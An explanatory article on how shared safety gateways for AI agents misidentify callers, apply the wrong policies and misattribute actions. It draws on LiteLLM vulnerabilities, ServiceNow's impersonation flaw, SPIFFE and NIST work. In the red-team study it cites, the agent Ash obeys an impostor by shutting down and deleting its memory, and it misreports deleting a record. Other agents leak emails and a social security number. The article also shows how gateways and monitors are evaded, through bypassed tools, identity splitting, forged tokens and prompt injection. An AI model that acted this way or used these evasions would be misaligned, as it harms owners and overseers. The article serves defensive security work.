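# Identity, attribution and policy confusion when many AI agents share one safety service

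## What a shared safety service does and what it must know

Many organisations now run several AI agents at once and send all their requests through one shared program, which checks each request, applies rules and keeps a log. This program can mistake one agent for another, apply rules written for a different agent, accept a false identity, or log an action under the wrong name. These faults rarely occur when each agent has its own checker. Some of them let through a payment that nobody authorised, while others leave an investigator with a log that looks orderly but names the wrong team.

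### Agents, principals and tenants

An *agent* is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The harness, the report's term for the ordinary software around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

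Each action takes the form of a *tool call*. The model writes the name of a tool, such as "issue refund", and its arguments, such as the order number and amount. Nothing outside the model changes until other software executes the call. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes the tool call as the moment when text turns into action, which makes it the natural place for a check.

An agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or organisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word in an older, more technical sense. There, a principal is the entity inside a computer system that receives permissions, and it is also the system's unit of accountability. In agent systems, the two senses can easily refer to different entities. For example, a software account may hold the permissions while a manager in accounts payable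 is accountable for how they are used.

A *tenant* is a customer, team or department whose agents and data should stay separate from those of others on the same service. The *safety service* is the shared gateway, guardrail or monitor that checks agents' requests or actions and can allow, change, block or log them. IBM's explainer *Agent gateway* (Hayes and Downie, 2026) describes such a gateway as one central control point between agents and everything they use. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* places the gateway Google sells at the entry and exit of all traffic between users, agents and tools.

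### Why organisations share one

Kodathala argues that an agent's permission checks should run on a separate machine, because an attacker who takes control of the agent also compromises any permission system inside the agent's own process. But a separate machine for every agent looks expensive, since each would need its own database, its own copy of the rules and somebody to look after it.

A shared service also lets the organisation write a rule once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what companies want from a gateway: fine-grained permissions, limits on agents that call each other in loops, the removal of sensitive data from tool calls, and logs that can be combined, without changes to the agents. Limits are hard to enforce from a component that sees only some of the calls, because one user's request can trigger hundreds of tool calls within seconds.

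The same book treats the single log as close to indispensable. When several agents contribute to a harmful result, someone has to match up their separate records, which the book calls intractable unless a central gateway gives every request a common identifier. That is a little strong, since agents could agree on a common identifier without a gateway. But a single agent that failed to pass the identifier on would break the link between the records, and a gateway that sees every call can enforce its use.

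### Three agents behind one gateway

Suppose a retailer runs three agents through one gateway, with these rules:

| Agent | Payments | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Up to $50 | None |
| Coding agent | None | May run code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from live systems |
| Finance agent | Up to $10,000 | A human must approve |

Now a request arrives to refund $450 to a customer. If the support agent sent it, the gateway should block it because the amount is over the limit. If the coding agent sent it, the gateway should also block it, because that agent may not make any payments. If the finance agent sent it, the gateway should hold it until a human approves it. The tool, customer and amount are the same in all three cases, so the gateway can't determine the right response from the refund details alone.

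### The path of a request

As an example of how the gateway reaches an answer, suppose the support agent issues a tool call for a smaller refund of $30 for a broken lamp.

The gateway first authenticates the caller. It checks that the request's *credential*, which the caller presents to prove its identity, is genuine and still valid. The credential is often a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. Kodathala's gateway is stricter with people who instruct an agent and requires a signature on every message. The sender's software computes the signature with that person's secret key from the message, the session, the time and a number that works only once, so an eavesdropper who copies the message cannot send it again.

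A valid credential proves only that somebody issued it. The gateway must also look up whose it is. This step, called resolution, returns a record such as "support agent, customer service department", which the gateway uses to select a *policy*, the set of rules it will apply to the request. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a commercial decision service for agents that organizes its policies by role, meaning the identity under which an agent acts. If a service like this resolves a credential to the wrong role, it also selects the wrong policy.

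The service then evaluates the request, and the tool's name is rarely enough to decide it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage servers, describes a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. The command is routine unless the number is zero, which takes the program down. The gateway in that design therefore passes the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and session details to the component that applies the rules. For the lamp, 30 is less than 50, so Shaw's service would return "allow". Its other possible answers are "deny" and "require approval".

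Software then has to act on the answer. In the set-up Shaw tested, a code library wraps each tool and runs it only after consulting the decision service. Other gateways forward or drop the call themselves.

Finally, the service must record each decision. Shaw's service stores the input of the call, the result of every rule, the version of the policy and an identifier that ties the record to the request. It writes the record before it answers, and if it cannot write, it gives no decision. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected its components in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, all on one laptop, and found no decision that had reached a client without leaving a record. In a control experiment, the database reported records as saved before they had reached the disk. Crashes then erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. The log's integrity check still passed, because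 a chain that is missing only its newest entries is still valid. In the strict version, which waited for the disk, 4,548 decisions came back after the client's two-second deadline, so the log shows what the service allowed, including calls that may never have run.

### Who is calling, which rules apply, whose action it was

The gateway has to determine who is calling, which rules apply to the request, and whose action it was. Kodathala works with two questions, who is asking and whether that caller may take the action. These are enough while every agent serves one person, because the log can copy the caller's name. Once an agent works for several people or departments, its name no longer shows whom it acted for, and the gateway has to get that information from somewhere else.

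The service identifies an agent from a credential and a lookup, chooses the rules from a table of policies, and records who acted in the fields of a log entry. A mistaken identity usually leads to the wrong rules and a wrong log entry, but any of the three can be wrong while the others are right, so the problem is not only one of authentication.

An identity error can cause harm even when the gateway applies the right rules and logs the right agent. The retailer runs two copies of its support agent, one for Germany and one for France, each with its own key. A faulty lookup returns the French copy's record when the German copy calls. The gateway still applies the right rules because both copies have the $50 limit, and the log entry is right because the log takes the agent's name directly from the key. But German refunds use up the French copy's hourly allowance, and if an operator switches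 off the German copy at the gateway, it keeps paying refunds.

*Policy confusion* occurs when the service applies a policy other than the one meant for a request, or no policy at all. Suppose the gateway correctly recognises the coding agent. The agent builds software for the finance department, so its key is named "finance-tools", and an administrator has attached the finance policy to every key whose name begins with "finance". When the agent requests to pay $2,000, the gateway should refuse outright, but it instead sends the request to a human approver, who may well approve it. The log accurately records which agent made the request and which policy the gateway applied.

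The log can be wrong even when the service identifies the agent and applies its policy correctly. Suppose the finance agent serves a northern and a southern business unit. It calls with its own valid key, the gateway applies the finance rules, and a manager approves a payment to a supplier of the northern unit. But the log takes the unit's name from a field that the agent fills in, and the agent has left "south" there from its previous job. *Attribution* means linking an action to the agent that took it and the principal behind it. This log entry is a *misattribution* because it records the wrong principal, and the southern unit's auditors will look for an invoice that their unit never had.

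All of these cases can happen without an attacker. When a caller does present an identity that is not its own and the service accepts it, this is called *spoofing*.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open source gateway of this kind that organisations run on their own servers. Applications send their requests to one address, and LiteLLM can pass each one to a language model from any of more than 100 providers, to a tool that follows the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools) or to another agent. Its makers recommend the gateway when more than one application or person sends requests, or when an organisation needs guardrails or logs in one place. A single application without those needs can use a code library instead.

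Callers present *virtual keys*, bearer tokens that the gateway issues. Each key can have its own list of permitted models, budget and rate limit. According to LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, a key can belong to a person, a team, or a person within a team, and in the paid version teams belong to organisations. The gateway charges the cost of a request to all of these levels at once and blocks the request if any of them is over budget. LiteLLM recommends team keys for production applications because they keep working when an employee leaves. However, no person is attached to a team key, so its spending can be traced only to the team. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier called a principal that several individuals use a "protection group".

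A key's powers depend partly on its owner. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an administrator's key can by default manage other keys, users and teams because it inherits its owner's role for those commands. For tools, the owner's permissions only set an upper limit on the key's access, and an administrator's role gives the key no extra access.

A *guardrail* in LiteLLM is a check on the traffic to and from a model. It can look for personal data, for example, or for prompt injection, which is text that someone plants to override a model's instructions. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, a guardrail can run before the model receives the request, while the model is running, after it has replied, or only on the logged text, when it can no longer stop anything. An administrator can turn a guardrail on for every request. Otherwise, it runs only when the request itself, or a key, team, model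 or policy, specifies it.

A policy is a group of guardrails, and its *attachments* apply it to all requests or only to particular teams, keys, models or tags. In an example from LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies*, a general policy covers everyone, and the finance team's policy inherits it and adds a compliance check and an audit logger. A policy can also remove guardrails, as in another example for an internal testing team. Headers on every response list the policies that matched and why. Attaching a policy to a team or key requires the paid licence. LiteLLM's budgets limit spending on model calls, so they would not stop a $450 refund. The retailer would have to write its $50 limit as a custom guardrail or build it into the payment tool.

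LiteLLM's request path differs from Shaw's in when it writes the log. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks for the key in a cache, a quick temporary store, and turns to the database only if the key is missing there. It then checks budgets and rate limits, forwards the request, returns the reply, and writes its logs in the background afterwards. The caller therefore doesn't wait for database writes, but the reply can arrive before the record exists.

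The agent's identity and the identity of the person behind it are sent separately. *Secure shared AI agents with identity-aware access and spend controls*, an article by LiteLLM engineer Kortam, describes a finance agent that several business units share. LiteLLM verifies the user and tells the agent who the user is. The agent then calls the model with its own credential and copies the user's name into a field called "user". The agent is responsible for this copying and, according to LiteLLM's *Agent Gateway (A2A Protocol)*, for returning the headers that assign costs to the right agent. LiteLLM's page on virtual keys warns that the caller sets the "user" field and can therefore change it. A mistake at this step is enough to cause the retailer's mix-up of north and south.

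LiteLLM comes up often in later sections because its faults are publicly documented. This does not show that it is worse than its rivals. Outsiders can read its code, and a closed product may have as many faults that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checker that stands between programs and the things they use is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) and a panel of specialists worked out what this would require. They proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permission in the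 cell where the two meet.

Anderson set three conditions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the third condition, they have no grounds for believing that the other two hold. Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the day, met none of them. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

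Agent gateways have trouble meeting the same conditions. Kodathala connected two agent systems to an external gateway and left their built-in tools for files, commands and the web switched on. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request that it could refuse. Kodathala guards against tampering by keeping the rules on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. Size is the hardest condition to meet. A service that also translates between a hundred model providers, balances load, tracks spending and serves a dashboard is not small in Anderson's sense.

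The three conditions don't include identifying the caller, though the scheme depends on it. Anderson wrote that the concept presupposes "positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times", and left that task to techniques outside the reference monitor. A monitor with one rule for everybody could work without identification, but when the rules differ by caller, as they do for the retailer's agents, the monitor also needs the caller's identity. Otherwise it can satisfy all three conditions and still apply the wrong agent's rules.

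Kodathala offers some evidence of how much this matters, using nine incidents from a two-week exercise in which researchers tried to subvert live agents. A gateway that tied each request to a verified person and checked the arguments of the call would have blocked all nine. Rules on arguments alone would have blocked four. A design that verified who had delegated authority to the agent but had no rules on arguments would have blocked none. Kodathala built the gateway that performed best and ran the comparison using stand-ins modelled on the rival designs, so the exact counts deserve caution.

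## How agents are identified and impersonated

A gateway can check a name only after someone has decided what the name refers to. This is rarely unclear for employees, because an employee is the same person from one day to the next. But an agent is made of parts that people can copy, edit and replace separately, and "the support agent" could refer to almost any of them.

### The layers of an agent's identity

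| Layer | What it is | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model that produces the text | A commercial model that all three agents call |
| Configuration | The instructions, tools, settings and stored memory that turn a model into a particular agent | The refund instructions and payment tool of the support agent |
| Running instance | One copy of the agent, from the moment it starts until it stops | The German copy |
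| Session | One continuous history of messages and tool results | The conversation about the broken lamp |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The customer service department |

An agent's identity at a given moment consists of its model, configuration, instance, session and principal. An identifier usually specifies only some of these. For example, the German support copy's key identifies its configuration and instance, but not which customer's refund it is working on.

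The relevant layer depends on the task. The $50 limit belongs to the configuration, so it should apply to every copy. An operator who wants to stop one runaway copy has to identify that instance. If the model's maker withdraws a faulty version, the operator has to find every agent that uses it, regardless of name.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how these layers differ. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, chat access and command lines. Four of the agents used the same model, Kimi K2.5, so they could not be told apart by model name. Each agent had its own text files of instructions, persona and memory, and could rewrite them. When a researcher demanded that an agent called Ash forget some names, Ash changed its configuration by removing them from its memory files, then said the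 record was gone. But the current session still contained the whole conversation, and another researcher caught the contradiction.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides a single agent differently, into model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails. The agent's builder chooses everything on that list after the model, so it counts as configuration here.

### Identifiers, credentials and attestations

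An *identifier* is a string that refers to something, such as "support-germany" or an email address. It doesn't prove who sent a request, because anybody can type it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that when requests include the AI system's name, any attacker can copy it. A gateway therefore also requires a credential.

An *attestation* is signed evidence of what software is running. For example, a machine can take a digital fingerprint of each program as it loads, and a security chip can sign the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. The recipient can then compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

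If an intruder replaces the retailer's finance agent with a different program and leaves the agent's key in place, the key still works, but the new program's fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. The attestation doesn't identify the principal, though, because the same approved program may work for the northern unit in the morning and the southern unit in the afternoon.

Most agents have only a credential to identify them, often a weak one. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards institute NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo write that bearer tokens and fixed API keys do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

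Binding a token to a key makes the token harder to use if it is stolen. One standard the article recommends for this is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret, and the token's issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short statement of what it is calling and when, and the receiver checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token. A thief who copies the token out of a log can't produce that signature, but one who has taken over the agent's machine can, because the agent's software has to be able to use the private key.

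None of this helps when people lend agents their own passwords and keys, which NIST describes as a common pattern, or when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under their own account. The agent then impersonates its user, so even actions the user never understood or agreed to look like the user's own.

### Workload identity, step by step

The agent also has to get its credential from somewhere. If an administrator pastes a secret into a file, anyone who reads the file can take over the identity. *Workload identity* does away with the pasted secret. A workload is a running piece of software, and it receives an identity on the strength of facts that the machine can observe about it. A widely used framework for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the German support agent, the process would go roughly like this:

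1. An administrator registers a name, which looks like a web address: the retailer's domain followed by a path such as "support/germany". With it go the conditions that a program must meet to receive the name, for example that it runs under a certain system account and from a certain software package.
2. A small helper program runs on every machine. It first proves to a central server which machine it is on, perhaps with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
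3. When the support agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and gathers facts about that process.
5. If the facts meet the registered conditions, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate. The server has signed the certificate, which ties the registered name to the key. It expires soon, often within an hour, and the helper replaces it before then.
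6. The agent connects to the gateway, shows the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The gateway checks the server's signature and reads the name.

The agent gets a key-bound credential based on an attestation. The gateway receives only the certificate, so it has to trust the server and the helper for the rest.

This fits ordinary software better than it fits AI agents. The helper examines a process, so if one program hosts twenty agents, all twenty receive the same name. Separate copies of a program also share a name unless the administrator writes conditions that distinguish them. The helper doesn't check the text that a program reads later, so an agent like Ash could rewrite all its instructions and keep its certificate. The model usually runs on a provider's computers, where the helper can't examine it. SPIFFE gives good evidence of which program is calling, but the gateway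 needs another way to identify the model, the session and the principal.

NIST has not yet settled how to apply all this to agents. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) present SPIFFE and SPIRE as one possible way to identify agents. They mostly ask questions, such as what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The proposed project covers agents inside companies and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

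The August article takes firmer positions. It says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 good enough for companies to start with, and newer standards such as WIMSE build on them. OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for granting one program limited access to another. Consumers' agents are harder to handle, because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second article in the series, followed in October.

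### Copies, one-minute agents and a new model overnight

Suppose the retailer starts a second German support copy for the Christmas rush. It has the same model, configuration and principal as the first, but its instance and sessions are new. The two copies count as one agent for the $50 limit but as separate agents for the off switch. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance. Their "instance" is roughly a chat session, which is narrower than a running copy, but the two-part form works for either. The gateway can then use whichever part it needs for a given task. Each copy still needs its own credential, because the gateway cannot reliably tell them apart if both load the same key from the same file.

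The coding agent starts a sub-agent that reads some test results and ends after a minute. The sub-agent has its own instructions and session, and works for the same principal. No administrator can register it by hand in that time. The coding agent could easily lend it a key, but then nobody can tell from the log which of the two acted. A separate certificate that lasts an hour is better, though it remains valid for 59 minutes after the sub-agent ends. NIST warns that many organisations deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be equally short-lived. The sub-agent's identity should also include a link to its parent, as Chan and colleagues recommend, so that investigators can trace its actions back to the agent that started it. Delegation tokens can carry that link, since they can name both parties.

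In the third puzzle, a provider replaces the model behind the finance agent overnight. The agent keeps its name, key, instructions and department, but it may behave differently. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of its identifier, since a system with a different model is a different system. This is clearly right for test results, because tests of the old model provide little evidence about the new one, and an approval based on those tests should lapse.

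But a new name starts a new record, and the gateway would lose track of the finance agent's earlier flagged payments. It seems better for the gateway to keep the agent's name and log the model version separately with every request. That works only if the provider announces its changes. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes a system's properties and tests.

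### Splitting and merging

When an agent loses its history by taking a new name, that is a case of *splitting*, in which one agent appears under two names. Suppose the retailer's monitor halts any agent with more than 10 flagged actions in a day. An agent with 14 should be halted, but if 7 arrive under one name and 7 under another, the monitor counts two agents below the limit and halts neither. With two names, the agent could take 20 flagged actions a day without being halted, and a coding agent that gave each of 50 sub-agents a new name could take 500. Splitting can also be unintentional, since an agent may call through two gateways, or use its own key for some calls and its user's key for others.

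*Merging* is the opposite error, in which two agents share a name. For example, if each agent has 6 flagged actions, both should keep running, but the monitor counts 12 under the shared name and halts both. The usual cause is a shared key, which some organisations use on purpose, as with LiteLLM's team keys.

Merging agents under one name leads a monitor to stop too much when it acts on total flags, but can lead it to stop too little when it acts on the rate of flagged requests. Suppose the monitor halts an agent when more than 5% of its requests are flagged. An agent with 12 flagged requests out of 20 is at 60%. If it shares a name with a busy agent that had no flags in 580 requests, their combined rate is 12 out of 600, or 2%, and the monitor halts neither.

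A gateway can protect itself by counting at several layers at once, as LiteLLM does with spending. A count for the whole department would catch the agent that split its actions 7 and 7, but it needs a higher limit than the count for a single agent. Otherwise, twelve well-behaved agents with one flagged action each would stop the whole department.

### A copied display name

Shapira and colleagues also tested what happens when someone tries to deceive an agent about who is giving it orders. The agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris and took instructions through the chat service Discord. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to chat, memory and tools. Every Discord user has a display name, which the user can change, and a user ID, which stays the same.

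A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel and tried again. Ash noticed that the user ID did not match and refused again.

The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange or its own suspicions. Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation, and mistook the researcher for its owner. It complied with a request to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and accepted a new name and a new administrator.

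Ash had treated an identifier as a credential. In the first channel, it was protected because it could compare the new name with an ID it had already seen in that session, but this protection disappeared when a new session began. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this depends on the platform having a stable ID, which is harder to arrange for an agent that works across many platforms. This fix also leaves the check to a language model that can edit its own instructions. Ordinary code that compares the ID before the model reads the message would be harder to manipulate.

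One success like this shows that the failure can happen but gives almost no evidence of how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples and didn't try to estimate failure rates. The case involved one agent with one model on one chat service, in an early set-up with few restrictions. An agent using a different model might have asked for proof. The mechanism is more general, though, because an agent that works out who its owner is from the conversation has to do so again in every new session, and an attacker can choose when to start one.

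### The missing check at ServiceNow

In January 2026 the security firm AppOmni disclosed a similar flaw in software that ServiceNow sells to large organisations for handling support tickets, password resets and other internal requests. The flaw let an outsider impersonate an employee, even an administrator, and direct ServiceNow's AI agents under that person's name.

ServiceNow's platform accepts messages from outside chat tools such as Slack and has to match each message to a ServiceNow account. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports that the platform needed only an email address to link an outside requester to an account. It did not ask for a second factor or a company login, so it did not verify that the sender controlled the account.

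The check on the chat tool itself used a fixed secret that was the same on every customer's installation, so it couldn't distinguish a company's own chat tool from anyone else's.

NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3, which is critical. ServiceNow had updated the installations it hosts in October 2025, before the disclosure, and supplied updates to customers who run their own. AppOmni called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The NVD entry states only that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The potential harm depends on the user and on the agents available. Aaron Costello, who found the flaw, told TechInformed that the more powerful the agents a company had built, the more an attacker could do.

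Costello also said that the conversation logs do not show whether somebody spoofed the user. An investigator who read only those logs would blame the employee. Costello advised looking for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address.

Some agents start work without a person logging in, so better authentication of people would not prevent every identity error. *Researchers flag AI identity flaw in ServiceNow & Salesforce* (Mitchell, 2026) describes agents that start when a new record, such as a support ticket, appears. Researchers at the security firm Reco found that such an agent can run with the wrong person's access, because the platform takes the identity from the record's fields or from the account that created the record. This can happen without anyone stealing a credential or tricking the model. Reco attributes the problem to configuration and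 design choices, not to a software defect that a vendor could patch.

### IDs for AI systems

Inside one company, the owner of the gateway can decide how to name the agents. But an agent that books hotels or phones strangers deals with people who can't access that company's register. Chan and colleagues propose giving such agents IDs that lead to information about the agent, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history.

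An ID in their scheme holds an identifier for one instance and its *attributes*, meaning any useful facts about that instance. They tentatively suggest a system card, a database of past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. A saved session would keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its past still affects how it behaves. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original.

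The recipient has to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that its stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues distinguish two attacks. In *ID spoofing*, the attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to somebody else. A digital signature can prevent this. In *instance spoofing*, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. The signature is still valid, so the defence has to tie the ID to the particular agent's output. Even a verified ID can contain mistakes by its author.

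The strongest example Chan and colleagues give for the scheme is an agent that malfunctions across many websites at once. Each site can cancel the agent's token, but that doesn't stop it from moving on to the next site. With a common ID, several sites can report the same agent to the company that runs it, which can then shut it down. Their example of scam phone calls is weaker, and they concede that investigators could probably trace the calls anyway and that IDs might only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) likewise accepts that existing access tokens could help to attribute incidents. It requires only a unique identifier for the instance and makes everything else optional.

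Privacy is a serious objection to agent IDs. Even without the user's name, an ID's timestamps and list of activities may be enough to identify the user. Websites could track an ID across visits, as they do with cookies. The company that runs the agent may keep a table linking IDs to accounts, which thieves could steal or governments could demand. Chan and colleagues also worry that services would use IDs to rank users and unfairly turn some away.

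Chan and colleagues expect outside pressure to lead agents to present IDs. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and services could slow down agents that have none. The researchers point to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without a central authority because browsers and search engines pushed for it. But people who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, and a strict rule could lock them out. Others could lend their IDs, or copy one session's text into a new one to break the link between the two sessions. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Two years later, US agencies still had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to the official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*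 (2026).

For a company's own gateway, adoption is an easier problem than privacy. The gateway can refuse requests without an ID, but a log that links every agent's session to the employee behind it is also a detailed record of what that employee did all day.

### When the right agent does the wrong thing

Authentication shows which agent is calling, but not whether someone has talked it into something. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent named Ash for a list of recent emails. The researcher was not Ash's owner and did not pretend to be, but Ash handed over 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but sent the whole email with the number still in it when asked for that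 instead. Neither agent was an impostor, so both would have passed even the strictest certificate check.

Booth and colleagues list prompt injection separately from authentication and ask how to prevent it and limit the damage. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech describes security guidance warning that compromised agents could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log.

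At the retailer, the finance agent might read an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account. The agent would present its own certificate, the gateway would select the finance policy, and the log would record the right agent and department. The only remaining safeguards would be the $10,000 limit and a manager, who might not notice the account number.

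## How a shared service mixes up its callers

A shared gateway can mistake one agent for another even when the caller uses its own valid credential and asks only for what its rules permit. This happens when the gateway mixes up its own records of who is calling, and it doesn't require anyone to steal a key or manipulate a model.

### What the callers share

*Isolation* means that one tenant or agent cannot read, change or inherit another's data, identity or rules. A gateway that serves a single agent is isolated automatically, because it holds nobody else's data. A shared gateway holds everybody's data in the same few places. To keep that data separate, it has to label each item with its owner and use the right label every time it stores or fetches one.

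| Shared part | What it holds | What should keep callers apart | What can cross over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Recent answers, such as whose credential this is | A label that differs for every caller | An identity and its permissions |
| Session store | Conversations and logins in progress | A session number tied to one caller | Another caller's conversation or login |
| Connection pool | Open lines to a database, which requests take in turn | A match between each answer and its question | Another caller's data |
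| Counter | Spending, requests and flagged actions | The name of the agent or team | A used-up allowance, or a halt |
| Log | Requests, decisions and errors | Rules on what goes in and who may read it | Secrets, including credentials |
| Model context | The text a language model reads before it answers | A separate context for each caller | Data and instructions |

The retailer's German and French support copies, which drew on one hourly allowance after a faulty lookup, had a counter problem.

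Model context is the exception, because software cannot enforce labels inside it. A programmer can fix a cache by choosing a better label, but once two callers' text is in the same context, the model may use any of it when judging either caller's request. Suppose the retailer's monitor is itself a language model and reviews ten requests from different agents together to save money. If the coding agent writes in its request that a manager has already approved the payments further down, that sentence could sway the monitor's verdict on the finance agent's payment.

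### The first twenty characters

The clearest public example of a labelling mistake comes from LiteLLM. Its callers normally present virtual keys, but a company can configure it to accept JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) from the company's own login system instead. A JWT is a string with three parts. The header names the signing algorithm, the middle part describes the user, and the signature lets a recipient check that the login system issued the token and that nobody has altered it.

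LiteLLM then needed the user's details, which it cached because fetching them for every request would be slow. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35030 Detail*, versions before 1.83.0 used the first 20 characters of the token as the label, or cache key, for each entry.

If a service labels callers by the first 20 characters of their JWTs, and a company's login system signs every token with the same algorithm, all the company's users will typically have the same label. The encoding uses four characters for every three characters of the original text, so the first 20 hold only the first 15 characters of the header. In a typical header, those contain only some punctuation and the name of the signing algorithm. The label is long enough to distinguish users, since 20 random characters with 64 possible values each would allow 64<sup>20</sup> labels, or about 10<sup>36</sup>.

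Suppose the retailer's three agents used this setting. At 9:00 the finance agent calls, and the gateway looks up its identity and caches it. At 9:01 the support agent calls with its own valid token, which starts with the same 20 characters. The gateway finds the cache entry stored under those characters and identifies the caller as the finance agent. When the support agent then asks to refund $450, the gateway applies the finance agent's rules, sends the request to a manager instead of refusing it, and logs it under the finance agent's name.

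NVD describes a deliberate version of this. Someone without an account could make up a token with the right opening characters and gain the identity and permissions of a legitimate user whose details were cached. The rest of the token could be nonsense, because the gateway accepted a cache match without verifying the token.

Neither NVD nor LiteLLM mentions honest users receiving each other's identities, but the mechanism they describe could cause this without an attacker. Colleagues with similar permissions might never have noticed the mix-up.

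In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaffer write that the fix was to label each entry with a hash of the whole token. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character changes the fingerprint completely. SHA-256, the function LiteLLM chose, gives different tokens different fingerprints for all practical purposes. Hashing also means the cache doesn't need to keep the tokens themselves as labels. Someone who stole a complete token would still get its owner's entry, because the copy has the same hash.

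GitHub rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which is critical, and NVD published it on 6 April 2026. The score reflects how much damage the flaw could do where it exists, but most installations were never affected because the setting was off by default. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, add that none of the customers on LiteLLM's own cloud service had switched it on. They don't say how many companies had switched it on for their own servers.

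### When a failed check still produces an identity

When a gateway can't work out who is calling, the safe response is to refuse the request. LiteLLM has had two faults in which it carried on with a substitute identity instead.

The first concerns tools that have their own login. A gateway in front of such a tool sometimes has to pass on a token that only the tool can check. LiteLLM had a special path for this in the part of the gateway that connects agents to tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), this path could replace a failed key check with an empty identity record, and the request then continued to the tools as if the check had succeeded. The security company Corgea shows the responsible code, which caught the two standard error codes for "not logged in" and "not permitted" and created a blank record in either case.

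The caller could use any made-up token, without having a valid key or impersonating another user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) says that an attacker could list the gateway's tools, call them, and reach the services behind them. At the retailer, those tools might include the payment tool.

A missing identity can be more dangerous than a wrong one. If the support agent is mistaken for the finance agent, at least the finance agent's rules apply, and a manager sees the payment. But if the retailer has attached all its payment limits to named agents and has no rule for other callers, none of the limits apply to a caller with no name. The log also won't name any agent for that request.

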